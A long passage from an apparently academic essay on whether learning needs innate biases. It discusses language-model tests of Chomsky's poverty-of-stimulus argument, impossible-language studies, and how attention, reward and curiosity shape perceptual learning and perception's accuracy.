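In a second test, the team trained the networks to turn statements into questions. The networks almost always began ordinary questions with the right word. When the two rules led to different questions, the networks followed the first-auxiliary rule more often than the main-clause rule. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they followed neither rule and usually picked the same auxiliary wherever it stood in the statement. Their training was consistent with several rules, and their biases led them to choose differently from a child.

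Yang and colleagues extended the test to four constructions and larger amounts of text. They trained small transformers on a mixture of speech and simple writing, after removing the sentences that directly supported the right rules, except from the text for the 100-million-word networks. The table shows how often the networks gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability, where guessing would score 50%.

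| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 10M words | 50M words | 100M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? | 56% | 54% | 52% |
| Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 68% | 72% | 82% |
| The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 53% | 65% | 73% |
| When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? | 78% | 85% | 92% |

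The team concludes that transformers can generalize from 10 million words without direct evidence. The second and fourth rows fit this conclusion, but the first row gives it little support, because the networks barely beat guessing on yes/no questions and didn't improve with more text. A much simpler model that uses only the previous four words scored 61% after training on the same 10 million words, so a score slightly above 50% needn't reflect any grasp of phrases. Children also learn faster. On sentences like those in the third row, they go from about 58% correct at age four to 89% at six, although the tests for children and networks differ too much for an exact comparison.

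Putting the direct evidence back into the text did not consistently help. The results for "wanna" also varied considerably between networks that differed only in their random seed, whereas Chomsky's argument starts from the fact that children who hear different samples of a language agree on its grammar.

### Giving a network a prior

Standard networks may have the wrong biases for learning from so few words, so Yang and colleagues tried three alternatives with 10 million words. One network first trained on nested brackets, another attended to words according to their place in a sentence's grammatical structure, and a third began with a preference for recent words that faded during training, to imitate a child's growing memory. The last two did better on broad tests of grammar, but none of the three biases consistently helped with the four disputed constructions. The network with grammatical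 guidance gained most on yes/no questions, as a nativist might expect.

Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths developed a more general method in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They began with a Bayesian learner whose prior favours certain kinds of formal language. A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules, such as a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They drew many languages from this prior and had a network practise learning each one from a few examples. After each attempt, they adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn such languages more quickly next time.

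The network's starting weights therefore encoded the prior. The network could learn a new formal pattern from a few examples, as the Bayesian learner could. It could also train on millions of words of real speech to children, which would have required far too much calculation for the Bayesian learner. On English, the network did slightly better than one with ordinary starting weights.

The practice languages gave this network its bias, as evolution might for a child. The experiment shows that a learner can have a strong bias towards structured patterns without storing any explicit rules, so failing to find explicit grammar rules in the brain would not refute nativism. But the researchers chose the prior and built its languages from operations such as repetition and recursion. The small gain on English suggests that these biases were either not quite right or not enough.

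### Languages that no child could learn

A learner with human biases should also find some languages very difficult. Every known language has rules that depend on phrases, but none seems to have a rule that puts a verb's ending four words after the verb. Chomsky and his colleagues called language models "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If they are right, we would learn little or nothing about English from a model's success with it.

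In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

The GPT-2 models had the lowest perplexity on ordinary English and the highest on text in which the words of every sentence were shuffled at random. The high perplexity on random shuffles is not evidence of bias. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, so a random shuffle adds nearly 22 bits of uncertainty that no learner could remove. Fixed shuffles, which rearrange all sentences of the same length in the same way, are more informative. Anyone who knows the rule can undo them, so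 an ideal learner with unlimited text would predict the shuffled sentences as well as the originals. The models did much worse on these shuffled sentences, and this difference must come from the learner or from its limited data.

The models had far less trouble with the subtler changes. Reversed sentences were only slightly harder to learn than English. A version that replaced verb endings with a marker four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", was also only slightly harder, although the models predicted a marker next to the verb more confidently. Kallini and colleagues also swapped internal states between sentences with singular and plural subjects to find where the models stored this information. Models trained on the natural and unnatural rules developed the same mechanism, which held the information at the subject and then passed it to the place where the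 marker was due, but it developed sooner with the natural rule.

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that this experiment doesn't test the claim about human beings, which is that they prefer distant relations based on phrases to ones based on counting. A marker four words away from its verb may be harder to learn just because it isn't next to the verb. A fair test would compare the counting language with one that puts the marker after the verb's object, however long the object is, as in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee".

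Later experiments also gave conflicting results on the basic finding. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) used translations of the same sentences in 12 languages. Each real language was easier for GPT-2 than its own shuffled or reversed versions, except that one mild shuffle of Italian made no significant difference. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English with its words shuffled in groups of three, so no level of difficulty separated the possible languages from the impossible ones.

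*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) made 54 comparisons between real languages and altered versions of them, across nine languages. The real language was easier for the models to learn in only 28, close to the 27 expected by chance. This count doesn't reflect the size of the differences, and many of the learning curves nearly coincided. It also combines results from very different changes. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder, while reversing whole sentences usually didn't.

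Results on reversed text depend heavily on the details of training. Kallini and colleagues found it slightly harder for models to learn than ordinary text, and Ziv and colleagues often found it slightly easier. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports more than twice the error on reversed sentences, from a single run in each condition. Ziv and colleagues split text into words differently from the earlier teams and used other training settings, but they argue that a real bias shouldn't disappear when such settings change.

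Kallini and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 prefers languages in which nearby words help to predict each other. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial languages made by interleaving several sequences. Interleaving abc with xyz, for example, gives axbycz, in which each symbol depends on the one two places back and not on its neighbour. With up to nine sequences interleaved, GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible score, but it took longer to learn as the distance between dependent symbols grew. A model that fills in hidden words, rather than predicting the next one, showed no such delay. In these simple languages, the bias towards nearby words affected how fast GPT-2 learned but not what it could learn, and the bias may come from the task of predicting words in order.

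Larger models seem less sensitive to unnatural word orders. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with newer models that had up to 14 billion weights. The table gives the increase in perplexity over ordinary English for GPT-2 and three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
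| Part of each sentence reversed | 9.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues argue that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, so they can handle any word order that preserves the meaning. However, the newer models had already been trained on vast amounts of ordinary text before they were given the altered sentences. They could learn to translate these back into a language they had already learned, which a child with an impossible first language could not do. Within the Qwen family, the gap for fixed shuffles didn't shrink between 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The results show that experience with one language can make a strange variant of it easy to learn, but not whether a large model would learn the variant easily as a first language.

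The evidence about humans is also uncertain. When adults learn invented rules, a brain network that includes Broca's area, which is important for language, responds differently to possible and impossible ones. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, agree with Chomsky about the models but admit that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible. It would be unethical to raise a child on a shuffled language to test whether the child could learn it.

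### What a different kind of learner can show

Many nativists think that none of this bears on children. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that a system which learns impossible languages as well as real ones can't tell us what mental structures children use. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, go further and argue that if a model learns even some impossible languages, that refutes the claim that it learns as people do. They add that models need far more data than children.

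They are right that such a model can't be a complete account of a child. But a learner can share one human bias and lack another. GPT-2, for example, may share our difficulty with distant relations but lack our bias against rules that count words. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend language models as model systems that can show how a learner could acquire and represent grammar, not as replacements for linguistic theory. They note that a network trained on strings of words may still represent phrases, just as a child who hears only sounds can represent more than sounds. They also cite an experiment in which networks given the same data learned either a linear or a hierarchical rule, depending on their training objective.

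A network would refute the fourth step of Chomsky's argument if it dependably found the right rule from the child's evidence, without biases specific to language. It wouldn't have to resemble a child. Chomsky's conclusion might still be true, since children could have a universal grammar that they don't strictly need, but this argument would no longer support it.

GPT-5.4 doesn't qualify as a counterexample, because it had far more text than a child hears. The small networks seriously challenge the argument for innate bias in the case of "wanna", but not yet in the case of yes/no questions, the example that made the argument famous. Yedetore and colleagues think their results favour an innate bias towards hierarchy, because the best general-purpose learners available failed. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because children also hear intonation, see what people are talking about and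 get answers when they speak, and a general-purpose learner with the same advantages might succeed.

Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, suggest changing the networks until impossible languages are as hard for them to learn as they presumably are for people. For example, today's models have nearly perfect memory for long stretches of text, and a network with a poorer memory might depend more on nearby words, as people do. If a general limit like this were enough to reproduce the human pattern, the bias that shapes our grammars would be innate but not specific to language.

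## How attention, reward and choice of experience shape what is learned

A learner with a limited memory has to leave out some of what it meets. The weighted total introduced with James's dogs shows how frequency and interest together determine what it keeps. The learner reduces

L = Σ p(x) · w(x) · e(x),

where p is frequency, w is interest and e is error.

Suppose a dog in the Vatican can represent only one feature of its surroundings, either the shapes of the statues or the smells at their bases. Statues make up 90% of what it encounters and have a weight of 1, while smells make up 10% and have a weight of 20. The dog makes no error on the feature it represents and an error of 1 on the other.

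| What counts | Cost of dropping statues | Cost of dropping smells | Feature the dog keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | Statues |
| Frequency and interest | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 | Smells |

Statues are nine times as common, so the dog keeps the smells whenever their weight is above 9.

This result depends on the dog having to choose between the features. A dog with room for both could bring both errors to zero, making L zero whatever the weights. The weights might still affect which feature it learned first, since errors with larger weights produce larger corrections, but two dogs with different interests could eventually represent the same things. The formula therefore implies that interest has the most lasting effect when capacity is scarce.

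An empiricist can reply that weighting only changes the effective statistics. If we multiply each frequency by its weight and rescale to add up to 1, statues make up 31% of the dog's effective experience and smells 69%. A dog without special interests would make the same choice if 69% of its inputs were smells. On this view, Spencer's law holds as long as we count each input by its weight.

The arithmetic is correct, but James could answer that the weights come from the dog. Nobody could find the figure of 69% by surveying the gallery. A custodian in the same room has different weights and so different effective statistics. The empiricist might add that the dog learned its weights, perhaps because certain smells led to food. But then food must already have mattered to the dog. The reply preserves the form of Spencer's law, but it no longer supports the view that the order of outside events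 is enough to shape a mind.

### Two tasks with the same stimuli

Attention affects what people notice. Heald, Van Hedger and Nusbaum (2017), in *Perceptual Plasticity for Auditory Object Recognition*, describe an experiment in which people on the telephone failed to notice that a different person had taken over the conversation. They could hear the change if the researchers told them to listen for it. Researchers can test whether attention also affects what people learn by giving them different tasks with the same stimuli.

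In *Attentional control of early perceptual learning*, Ahissar and Hochstein (1993) had people practise two tasks that used exactly the same simple images, each made of many small elements. One task depended on the orientation of individual elements and the other on the overall shape. People improved a great deal with practice, but practising one task did not make them better at the other.

The same image could require different responses in the two tasks, so the tasks might have differed in more than attention. Ahissar and Hochstein arranged the images so that each one required the same response in both tasks, and told people which feature to attend to. Learning on one task still did not transfer to the other. Two people could thus see the same images and give the same answers, yet improve at different tasks.

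Ahissar and Hochstein concluded that attention controls changes at early stages of visual processing, partly because visual learning is often specific to basic features such as orientation. Performance alone can't show that the early stages change, since practice might instead improve how later stages use their output. Brain recordings provide more direct evidence.

In *Neural circuits underlying adaptation and learning in the perception of auditory space*, King, Dahmen and colleagues (2011) review one such experiment, which Daniel Polley and colleagues published in 2006. Polley's team trained some rats to recognize sounds of a particular frequency, which we hear as pitch, and others to recognize sounds of a particular loudness. Neurons in the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area changed their responses in ways that depended on the task. Both groups heard the same set of sounds,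 so the statistics of the sounds can't explain this difference.

Other experiments in the review suggest that behaviour matters but leave more explanations open. An earplug in one ear disrupts an adult ferret's ability to locate sounds, because the brain relies on differences between the two ears. Ferrets that practised locating sounds adapted within days, and improved faster and further if they practised more often, while untrained ferrets remained severely impaired for at least several weeks. Adult barn owls also adjusted their internal map of auditory space more when they hunted live prey than when they ate dead mice. However, the trained ferrets also found out whether each response was right, and the hunting owls heard moving animals, so the groups differed in their experience as well as their interest in it.

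If the brain gives some inputs more weight, some signal must carry that weighting to the sensory cortex. This signal may come from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that combines sensory information with information about value. Macedo-Lima, McCollum and Caras (2026), in *Perceptual training selectively strengthens top-down signaling to sensory cortex*, recorded its activity in gerbils. The gerbils learned to drink from a spout during steady noise and to avoid a mild shock by moving away when the noise began to fluctuate in loudness. Over ten days, they learned to detect increasingly weak fluctuations.

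As the gerbils improved, their orbitofrontal cortex sent stronger signals to the auditory cortex after correct detections. These signals also differed more clearly between strong and weak fluctuations. Signals from the same region to the visual cortex didn't strengthen. An interest in sound would require this kind of selectivity. But the measured signals came after the animal had decided to leave the spout, so they couldn't have helped it detect the fluctuation it had just heard. They might have affected what it learned for the next trial, although the experiment didn't test this.

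### What mice learn without reward

Training also exposes an animal to the stimuli repeatedly, so changes in its brain might come from exposure rather than reward. Polley's team could rule this out by comparing two tasks, but comparing the same animals before and after training would not rule it out.

In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) directly compared training with exposure. Mice ran on a floating ball through virtual corridors with natural textures, such as leaves, on the walls. In one group, thirsty mice could get water in one corridor but not in another. After about two weeks, they licked in anticipation mainly in the corridor with water. A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods, but these mice weren't thirsty and received no water. The team recorded 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at a time across the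 visual cortex.

In both groups, many neurons in the medial visual areas, towards the midline of the brain, began to respond selectively to one texture or the other. This did not happen in mice that ran through corridors with plain gratings on the walls, so the change came from the textures, not just from running in a virtual world. The team then introduced a new section of the leaf photograph, without a reward. The mice in training learned to stop licking for it, and their neural responses to the two leaf patterns became more distinct. The same neural change occurred in the other group, although neither pattern had ever led to water for those mice.

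Reward did have its own effect in the anterior visual areas, which are further forward in the brain. In the trained mice, some neurons there grew more active as the mouse approached the expected water and fell quiet when the water arrived. These neurons were also more active in the new leaf corridor when the mouse licked than when it didn't. The mice without rewards did not develop this signal.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether exposure made later learning easier. Eleven new mice spent ten days in textured corridors without rewards, seven spent the same time in corridors with gratings, and five had neither experience. All three groups then trained for five days with water as a reward. On the first day they had to lick for the water, only the mice that had already seen the textures could distinguish the corridors. By the end of training, all three groups performed well.

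In *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning*, Schmid, Haziq and colleagues (2024) found much the same with sounds. Their mice had to go left if the pitch of a sound rose and right if it fell. Some mice also heard about 3,600 such sounds a day in their home cages, either before training or between sessions. These mice learned the task faster, but the others caught up after three more weeks of practice. The main comparisons of speed covered only the faster learners in each group, so they may not apply to every mouse.

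The team also trained artificial networks on a similar task. Exposure before training did not help a single-layer network. The networks that best matched the mice had early layers that learned from the statistics of the sounds and later layers that learned from the correct answers. In such a network, how often sounds occur helps determine which features are available, and reward determines how the network uses them.

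This division works well only if the features that stand out in the statistics are also the ones that matter for the task. Suppose the sounds in some environment have a variance of 9 in pitch and 1 in loudness. A learner that gets no feedback and can keep only one of these features loses less information by dropping loudness. This gives it a head start on a task that depends on pitch, but leaves it without the information it needs for one that depends on loudness. To keep loudness instead, it would need to weight errors in loudness more than nine times as heavily as errors in pitch.

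The order of experience can also change perception without any reward, as Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021) showed with pictures of faces in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*. In everyday life, a face looks larger as it approaches but remains the same face. In the experiment, people saw a medium-sized face and a large one in quick succession, each for a tenth of a second. Some people always saw the same face at both sizes, while others saw one face change into another as its size changed.

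People who saw the natural sequences became better at telling the two faces apart at the large size, and people who saw the unnatural sequences became worse. Their ability to tell the same faces apart at a small size, or to tell other faces apart, hardly changed. One group improved after seeing natural sequences, then got worse after seeing unnatural ones. In earlier experiments on adult macaques, similar sequences had changed how neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognizing objects, responded to objects of different sizes. This is close to Spencer's law, since the brain came to treat two views as alike because one regularly followed the other.

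Some adjustments to how often stimuli occur don't require an animal to be awake. King and colleagues describe neurons in anaesthetized ferrets that adapted to the recent range of loudness differences between the two ears. When the differences varied less, the neurons responded more sharply to small changes. The ferrets couldn't attend to the sounds, so this adaptation doesn't depend on interest. Human listeners also became more sensitive to sound location under similar conditions.

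Zhong's experiment did not rule out an effect of attention. Screens covered 270 degrees of each mouse's view, so the mouse had little else to look at. In both groups, many neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to the new leaf pattern when it first appeared, and fewer did so after a week. Novelty therefore affected their responses even without a water reward. The experiment shows that most of the change doesn't need a reward, but it doesn't show that the change would occur in a mouse attending to something else.

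The mice in Zhong's recordings were at least two months old, so exposure to textures can still reshape the visual cortex of an adult. This qualifies a common view, stated in *Learning, neural plasticity and sensitive periods*, that frequent exposure can refine sensory representations early in life, but attention and other internal processes increasingly control such changes as an animal matures.

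### Reward and the precision of a code

A learner can also represent every stimulus but represent some more precisely than others. Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, calculated how a system with limited resources should distribute its precision. Suppose that the system has to choose the greater of two stimuli, s₁ and s₂. If all mistakes cost the same, the best code minimizes

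∬ f(s₁, s₂) · P(error) ds₁ ds₂,

where f is how often the pair occurs and P(error) is the chance that the code leads to the wrong choice. If the reward is proportional to the stimulus that the system chooses, a mistake costs the difference between the two stimuli. The best code then minimizes

∬ f(s₁, s₂) · P(error) · |s₁ − s₂| ds₁ ds₂.

These are two cases of the weighted total, with w always 1 in the first and equal to |s₁ − s₂|, the amount of reward at stake, in the second.

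Schaffner and colleagues tested the theory by asking people which of two striped patches was closer to diagonal. Nearly horizontal and nearly vertical stripes were the most common, as in natural scenes. One condition paid people a fixed amount for each correct choice, and the other paid them more for choosing a more diagonal patch. The theory predicts that paying by angle will shift some precision from the common orientations to the rare diagonal ones, where a mistake can be expensive.

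To measure this shift, the team described the precision at each orientation s by

J(s) ∝ k · f(s)^q.

Here k is the total amount of resources and q determines how closely precision follows frequency. When people earned more for diagonal patches, k hardly changed, but q fell during training and ended 0.38 lower than with fixed payments. If one orientation is four times as common as another, this reduces its advantage in precision by a factor of 4^0.38, or about 1.7. People remained better at judging the common orientations in both conditions, so reward weakened the effect of frequency without removing it.

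To test whether people had simply become more careful when choosing between patches worth more money, the team also asked them to reproduce the orientation of a single patch before and after training. After training in which payment depended on angle, their estimates of diagonal patches became more consistent relative to their estimates of the others. A further experiment found this change only at the places on the screen where people had trained, which suggests a change at an early stage of vision, where different cells respond to different parts of the visual field. The statistical evidence for both results was fairly weak, with values close to the usual cut-off.

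Artificial networks with limited capacity showed why reward might need to affect such an early stage. The team trained a network to make as many correct choices as possible, then froze its early layers and retrained the later ones to earn as much reward as possible. Even with large later layers, this network earned less reward than one trained to maximize reward from the start, because its early layers had discarded information about the diagonals that the later layers could not recover. When the team unfroze the early layers, the two networks could earn equal reward.

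Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Rational inattention in mice*, found similar shifts in seven mice. The mice turned a wheel to choose the more vertical of two striped patches and received milkshake only if they were right. In one condition every correct choice earned the same amount, in another it earned more the closer the chosen patch was to vertical, and in a third it earned more the closer the patch was to horizontal. Even in the third condition, the mice had to choose the more vertical patch to earn anything. The rewards changed between conditions, but the correct answers and the frequencies of the stripes did not, with horizontal stripes always more common.

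A model fitted to the mice's choices showed precision shifting towards whichever stripes, vertical or horizontal, earned more reward. The team calculated that using the wrong distribution of precision could reduce a mouse's reward by roughly 10 to 20%. The mice were also less precise about common horizontal stripes than about nearly vertical ones, even when all correct choices were equally rewarded. The team found that this can be the best policy when perception and decisions are noisy, so precision does not always follow frequency. They inferred these patterns from behaviour and did not observe them in neurons.

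Competition between features may explain why these experiments seem to conflict with Zhong's finding that the visual cortex changes in much the same way without reward. Zhong's mice saw two conspicuously different textures, and the texture also predicted water. Exposure and reward therefore favoured the same distinction, and the mice did not have to give up one texture to represent the other. In the experiments of Schaffner and Grujic, greater precision for some orientations meant less for others. Ahissar and Hochstein's images and Polley's sounds also had two features that could compete for a learner's attention. This explanation fits the formula, but testing it would require varying reward and competition in the same experiment.

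### Learners that choose their data

Interest can also change p(x) by leading a learner towards some inputs and away from others. If the dog spends so much time at the pedestals that smells make up 60% of what it encounters, it will keep the smells even if both features have a weight of 1, because dropping them would add 0.6 to its loss, compared with 0.4 for dropping the statues.

Weighting an input and seeking it out have the same effect in the formula, but only seeking it out brings new information. Suppose the dog is estimating the typical strength of a smell that varies from day to day. Twenty independent sniffs reduce its expected error by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, compared with a single sniff, while counting one sniff twenty times doesn't reduce it at all. The theorems about merging opinions require shared data, so they don't apply to learners that choose different inputs.

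A researcher can separate the effect of choosing data from the effect of the data itself by giving the data one learner chose to another learner. Richard Held and Alan Hein did something close to this with kittens in 1963, as *Rediscovering Richard Held* recounts. They raised the kittens in the dark, except during sessions in a lit apparatus like a carousel. One kitten walked freely and pulled another in a carrier, so both saw much the same changing scene. Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface with a shallow drop visible on one side and a deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

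Held and Hein concluded that an animal needs to move itself to develop normal visually guided behaviour. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports the objection that the passive kittens may have seen just as well as the active ones, but not yet learned to connect what they saw with how to move. Two of the passive kittens behaved normally after two days in the light. This fits the objection, since a missing connection might be quick to learn, but their vision itself may also have developed quickly. The passive kittens may also have paid less attention to a scene they couldn't control.

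The kittens' experience also differed in one important way, even if the images were identical. The active kitten could learn how its view would change if it took a particular step:

p(next view | present view, step).

The passive kitten could learn only which views tended to follow others:

p(next view | present view).

An empiricist can therefore attribute the difference to experience, provided that experience includes the learner's own actions. Passive experience is enough for some purposes. The networks trained on video from children's head cameras learned to recognize objects, although they were as passive as the kittens in the carrier. But they didn't control a body, so their success doesn't show whether they could have learned to avoid a cliff.

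Human infants choose some of their experience long before they can walk, by deciding where to look. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Robert Fantz found that newborns look longer at patterned surfaces than at plain ones. Such preferences give the visual system more edges and contrasts than looking at random would. Experience can then change these preferences. The monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues raised without seeing faces looked more at hands.

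Infants also look longer at some events because of what they have already seen. In 2012, Celeste Kidd and colleagues showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of objects appearing on a screen, and calculated how surprising each event was, given those before it. A common measure of surprise is

−log₂ p,

where p is the probability that a good statistical learner would give the event. An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprise of 6 bits. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. This would be a useful strategy for a learner, since predictable events have little to teach it and very surprising ones may be too hard to learn from. But looking times can't prove that the infants were choosing what to learn, since they might also look away from complicated events because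 they can't keep up.

Engineers have built a similar preference into artificial agents, which may have to explore a game or a maze for a long time before they find any reward. A simple method is to reward the agent for its own prediction errors. After each action, the agent compares the result it expected with the one it observed, and receives the reward

r = (observed result − predicted result)².

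An agent rewarded for its prediction errors gets a high reward in unfamiliar places. The reward falls as the agent learns to predict them, so the agent moves on. But the reward doesn't fall when results are random, so the agent can stay indefinitely in front of a television showing static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

One solution, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the agent for learning progress, meaning how much its error falls. Suppose an agent can visit a room with a learnable pattern or a room with a television showing static. Its error halves with each visit to the first room and stays the same in the second.

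| Visit | Error on the pattern | Error on the static | Progress on the pattern | Progress on the static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0 |

An agent that seeks errors will prefer the static from the second visit onwards, while one that seeks progress will prefer the pattern until it has almost nothing left to learn from it. Progress is harder to measure than error because an agent has to compare its errors over time and may mistake a run of luck for learning.

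Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried another solution in 2017. Their agent predicted only the features of its surroundings that were relevant to its actions, so it could ignore things like leaves moving in the wind. But this doesn't help if the agent can control the source of the noise. In 2018, Yuri Burda, Pathak and others put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel to a random picture. The television greatly slowed the agent's progress through the maze.

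Curiosity of this kind is much more general than a dog's interest in smells, because it doesn't favour any particular subject. An empiricist could build it into a learner and still hold that the learner's content comes from experience. Two curious learners with similar senses and abilities might end up studying the same regularities, even if they found them in a different order. But what counts as noise depends on the learner. A sermon in the Vatican may be nearly as unpredictable to a dog as static, so a dog that sought learning progress would soon go back to the pedestals. A visitor who knew a little Italian might stay and learn more.

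## Whether goals lead learners to represent the world accurately

If a learner's interests affect what it attends to and how precisely it perceives, learners with different interests may end up living in different worlds. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll thought that animals do. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he used the German word Umwelt for the world as it exists for a particular animal, and his best-known example was the tick. A female tick waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin. She then lets go, and if she lands on something warm, she finds a patch with little hair and starts to feed. Uexküll thought the tick's world contained little besides these cues. Biologists have since found that ticks respond to others, such as carbon dioxide, but the list is still short.

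A deer and a dog are much the same to Uexküll's tick, because both are warm and smell of butyric acid. The tick misses nearly everything else about them, but it is right about those two features. A more troubling possibility is that useful perception also distorts the features it represents, so that very different things seem alike.

### Perception tuned to payoff

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, in *The interface theory of perception*, argue that natural selection usually favors useful perceptions over accurate ones. They compare our senses to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon helps us open or delete a file that is neither blue nor rectangular. They think physical objects, and even space and time, are icons of this kind. One of their examples is a jewel beetle whose males look for the glossy, dimpled brown wing cases of females. When people threw away beer bottles with the same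 look, the males swarmed over the bottles and ignored the females.

Their main argument concerns resources that are best in moderation. An animal with too little water dies of thirst, and one with too much drowns. We can see the consequences in a small example, adapted from Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. A frog needs slightly salty water for its eggs. Suppose that pools have eight equally common levels of salt, and that the payoffs for laying eggs in them, from the freshest to the saltiest, are

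0, 2, 8, 10, 10, 8, 2, 0.

The frog can see only four colours. An ordered code gives one colour to salt levels 1 and 2, the next to levels 3 and 4, and so on. A code tuned to payoff gives blue to levels 4 and 5, green to 3 and 6, yellow to 2 and 7, and red to 1 and 8. The freshest and saltiest pools look identical under this code because both are useless for eggs.

Now let the frog choose between two random pools, taking the one whose colour has the higher average payoff. With the payoff code, the colours are worth 10, 8, 2 and 0. The better pool is blue in 7 of the 16 possible pairs of colours, green in 5, yellow in 3 and red in 1, so the frog earns

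(7 × 10 + 5 × 8 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 7.25

on average. With the ordered code, two colours are worth 9 and two are worth 1, and the frog earns 7. The difference is small, but in the standard equation for evolutionary games, a strategy's share x of the population grows at the rate

x · (f − φ),

where f is the strategy's payoff and φ is the population's average. Any lasting advantage in payoff therefore lets the better code take over.

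In the simulations that Hoffman and colleagues describe, codes tuned to payoff routinely drove codes that preserved the order of resource amounts to extinction. The exception was when payoff always rose or always fell as the resource increased, because a code tuned to payoff then preserves that order too. They expect this to be rare, because such functions are a vanishingly small share of all possible functions and because animals have to keep many things within limits.

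Hoffman and colleagues count a perception as accurate, or "veridical", if it preserves the structure of the world, which here means the order of the salt levels. The two codes are equally good if judged by how much information they carry, since eight equally likely levels contain 3 bits and either code gives the frog 2 of them. But only the payoff code makes opposite extremes look alike. This is a real distortion, but it is far from showing that objects and space are icons. The simulations also assume a world in which resources exist in different amounts.

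Prakash, Stephens and colleagues support the argument with a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They compare two strategies that use the same percepts to make choices. The "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each percept and compares the payoffs of those states. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over every state that could have caused the percept. Suppose one pool's colour could come from three salt levels, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and payoffs 10, 0 and 0, while another pool has a certain payoff of 6. The Truth strategy values the first pool at 10 and chooses it. The Fitness-only strategy chooses the second, because the first pool's average payoff is only 4.

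This is a good reason not to act on a single best guess, but a learner can avoid doing that and still represent the world. Ordinary decision theory recommends averaging over possible states, and a frog could do so by representing the salt levels and their probabilities. It could also store one average payoff for each colour, which is enough as long as the payoffs stay the same. Prakash and colleagues note that fitness also depends on the animal's state and activity, such as whether it is hungry, feeding or mating, but they hold these fixed when they compare the strategies.

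### Adding a second goal

Suppose that the frog also eats larvae, which are most plentiful in fresher pools. The payoffs for feeding, from the freshest pool to the saltiest, are

8, 10, 10, 8, 2, 2, 0, 0.

A code tuned to this goal would give one colour to levels 2 and 3 and another to levels 1 and 4, which lie on either side of the best range. It would give a third colour to levels 5 and 6 and the last to levels 7 and 8. In every case the frog knows its current goal and prefers whichever colours suit it.

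| Code | Average payoff for eggs | Average payoff for food | Average if both goals are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to eggs | 7.25 | 5.38 | 6.31 |
| Tuned to food | 6.50 | 7.25 | 6.88 |
| Ordered | 7.00 | 7.13 | 7.06 |

The ordered code does best over both goals together, though it isn't the best for either one. A frog that could change its code whenever it changed its goal would do better, with an average of 7.25. The argument for accuracy therefore holds only if the animal has a variety of goals and can't rebuild its perceptual system for each one.

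Berke and colleagues tested this with simulated evolution. Each of 1,000 animals saw 11 levels of a resource in two colours. Each animal made 100 choices per generation, and those that earned more had more offspring. Only about 1% of the possible codes were ordered, so the populations began with very few. With one payoff function, an ordered code became the most common in 8% of simulations. This rose to 12% with five functions, to more than half with 200 and to 97% with 2,000.

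The number of goals mattered less than how much they differed. The 2,000 functions were random, so many of them resembled one another. When Berke and colleagues used only two functions, chosen to overlap very little, ordered codes won in every simulation. When the two functions overlapped by about 50%, ordered codes won in 91% of simulations.

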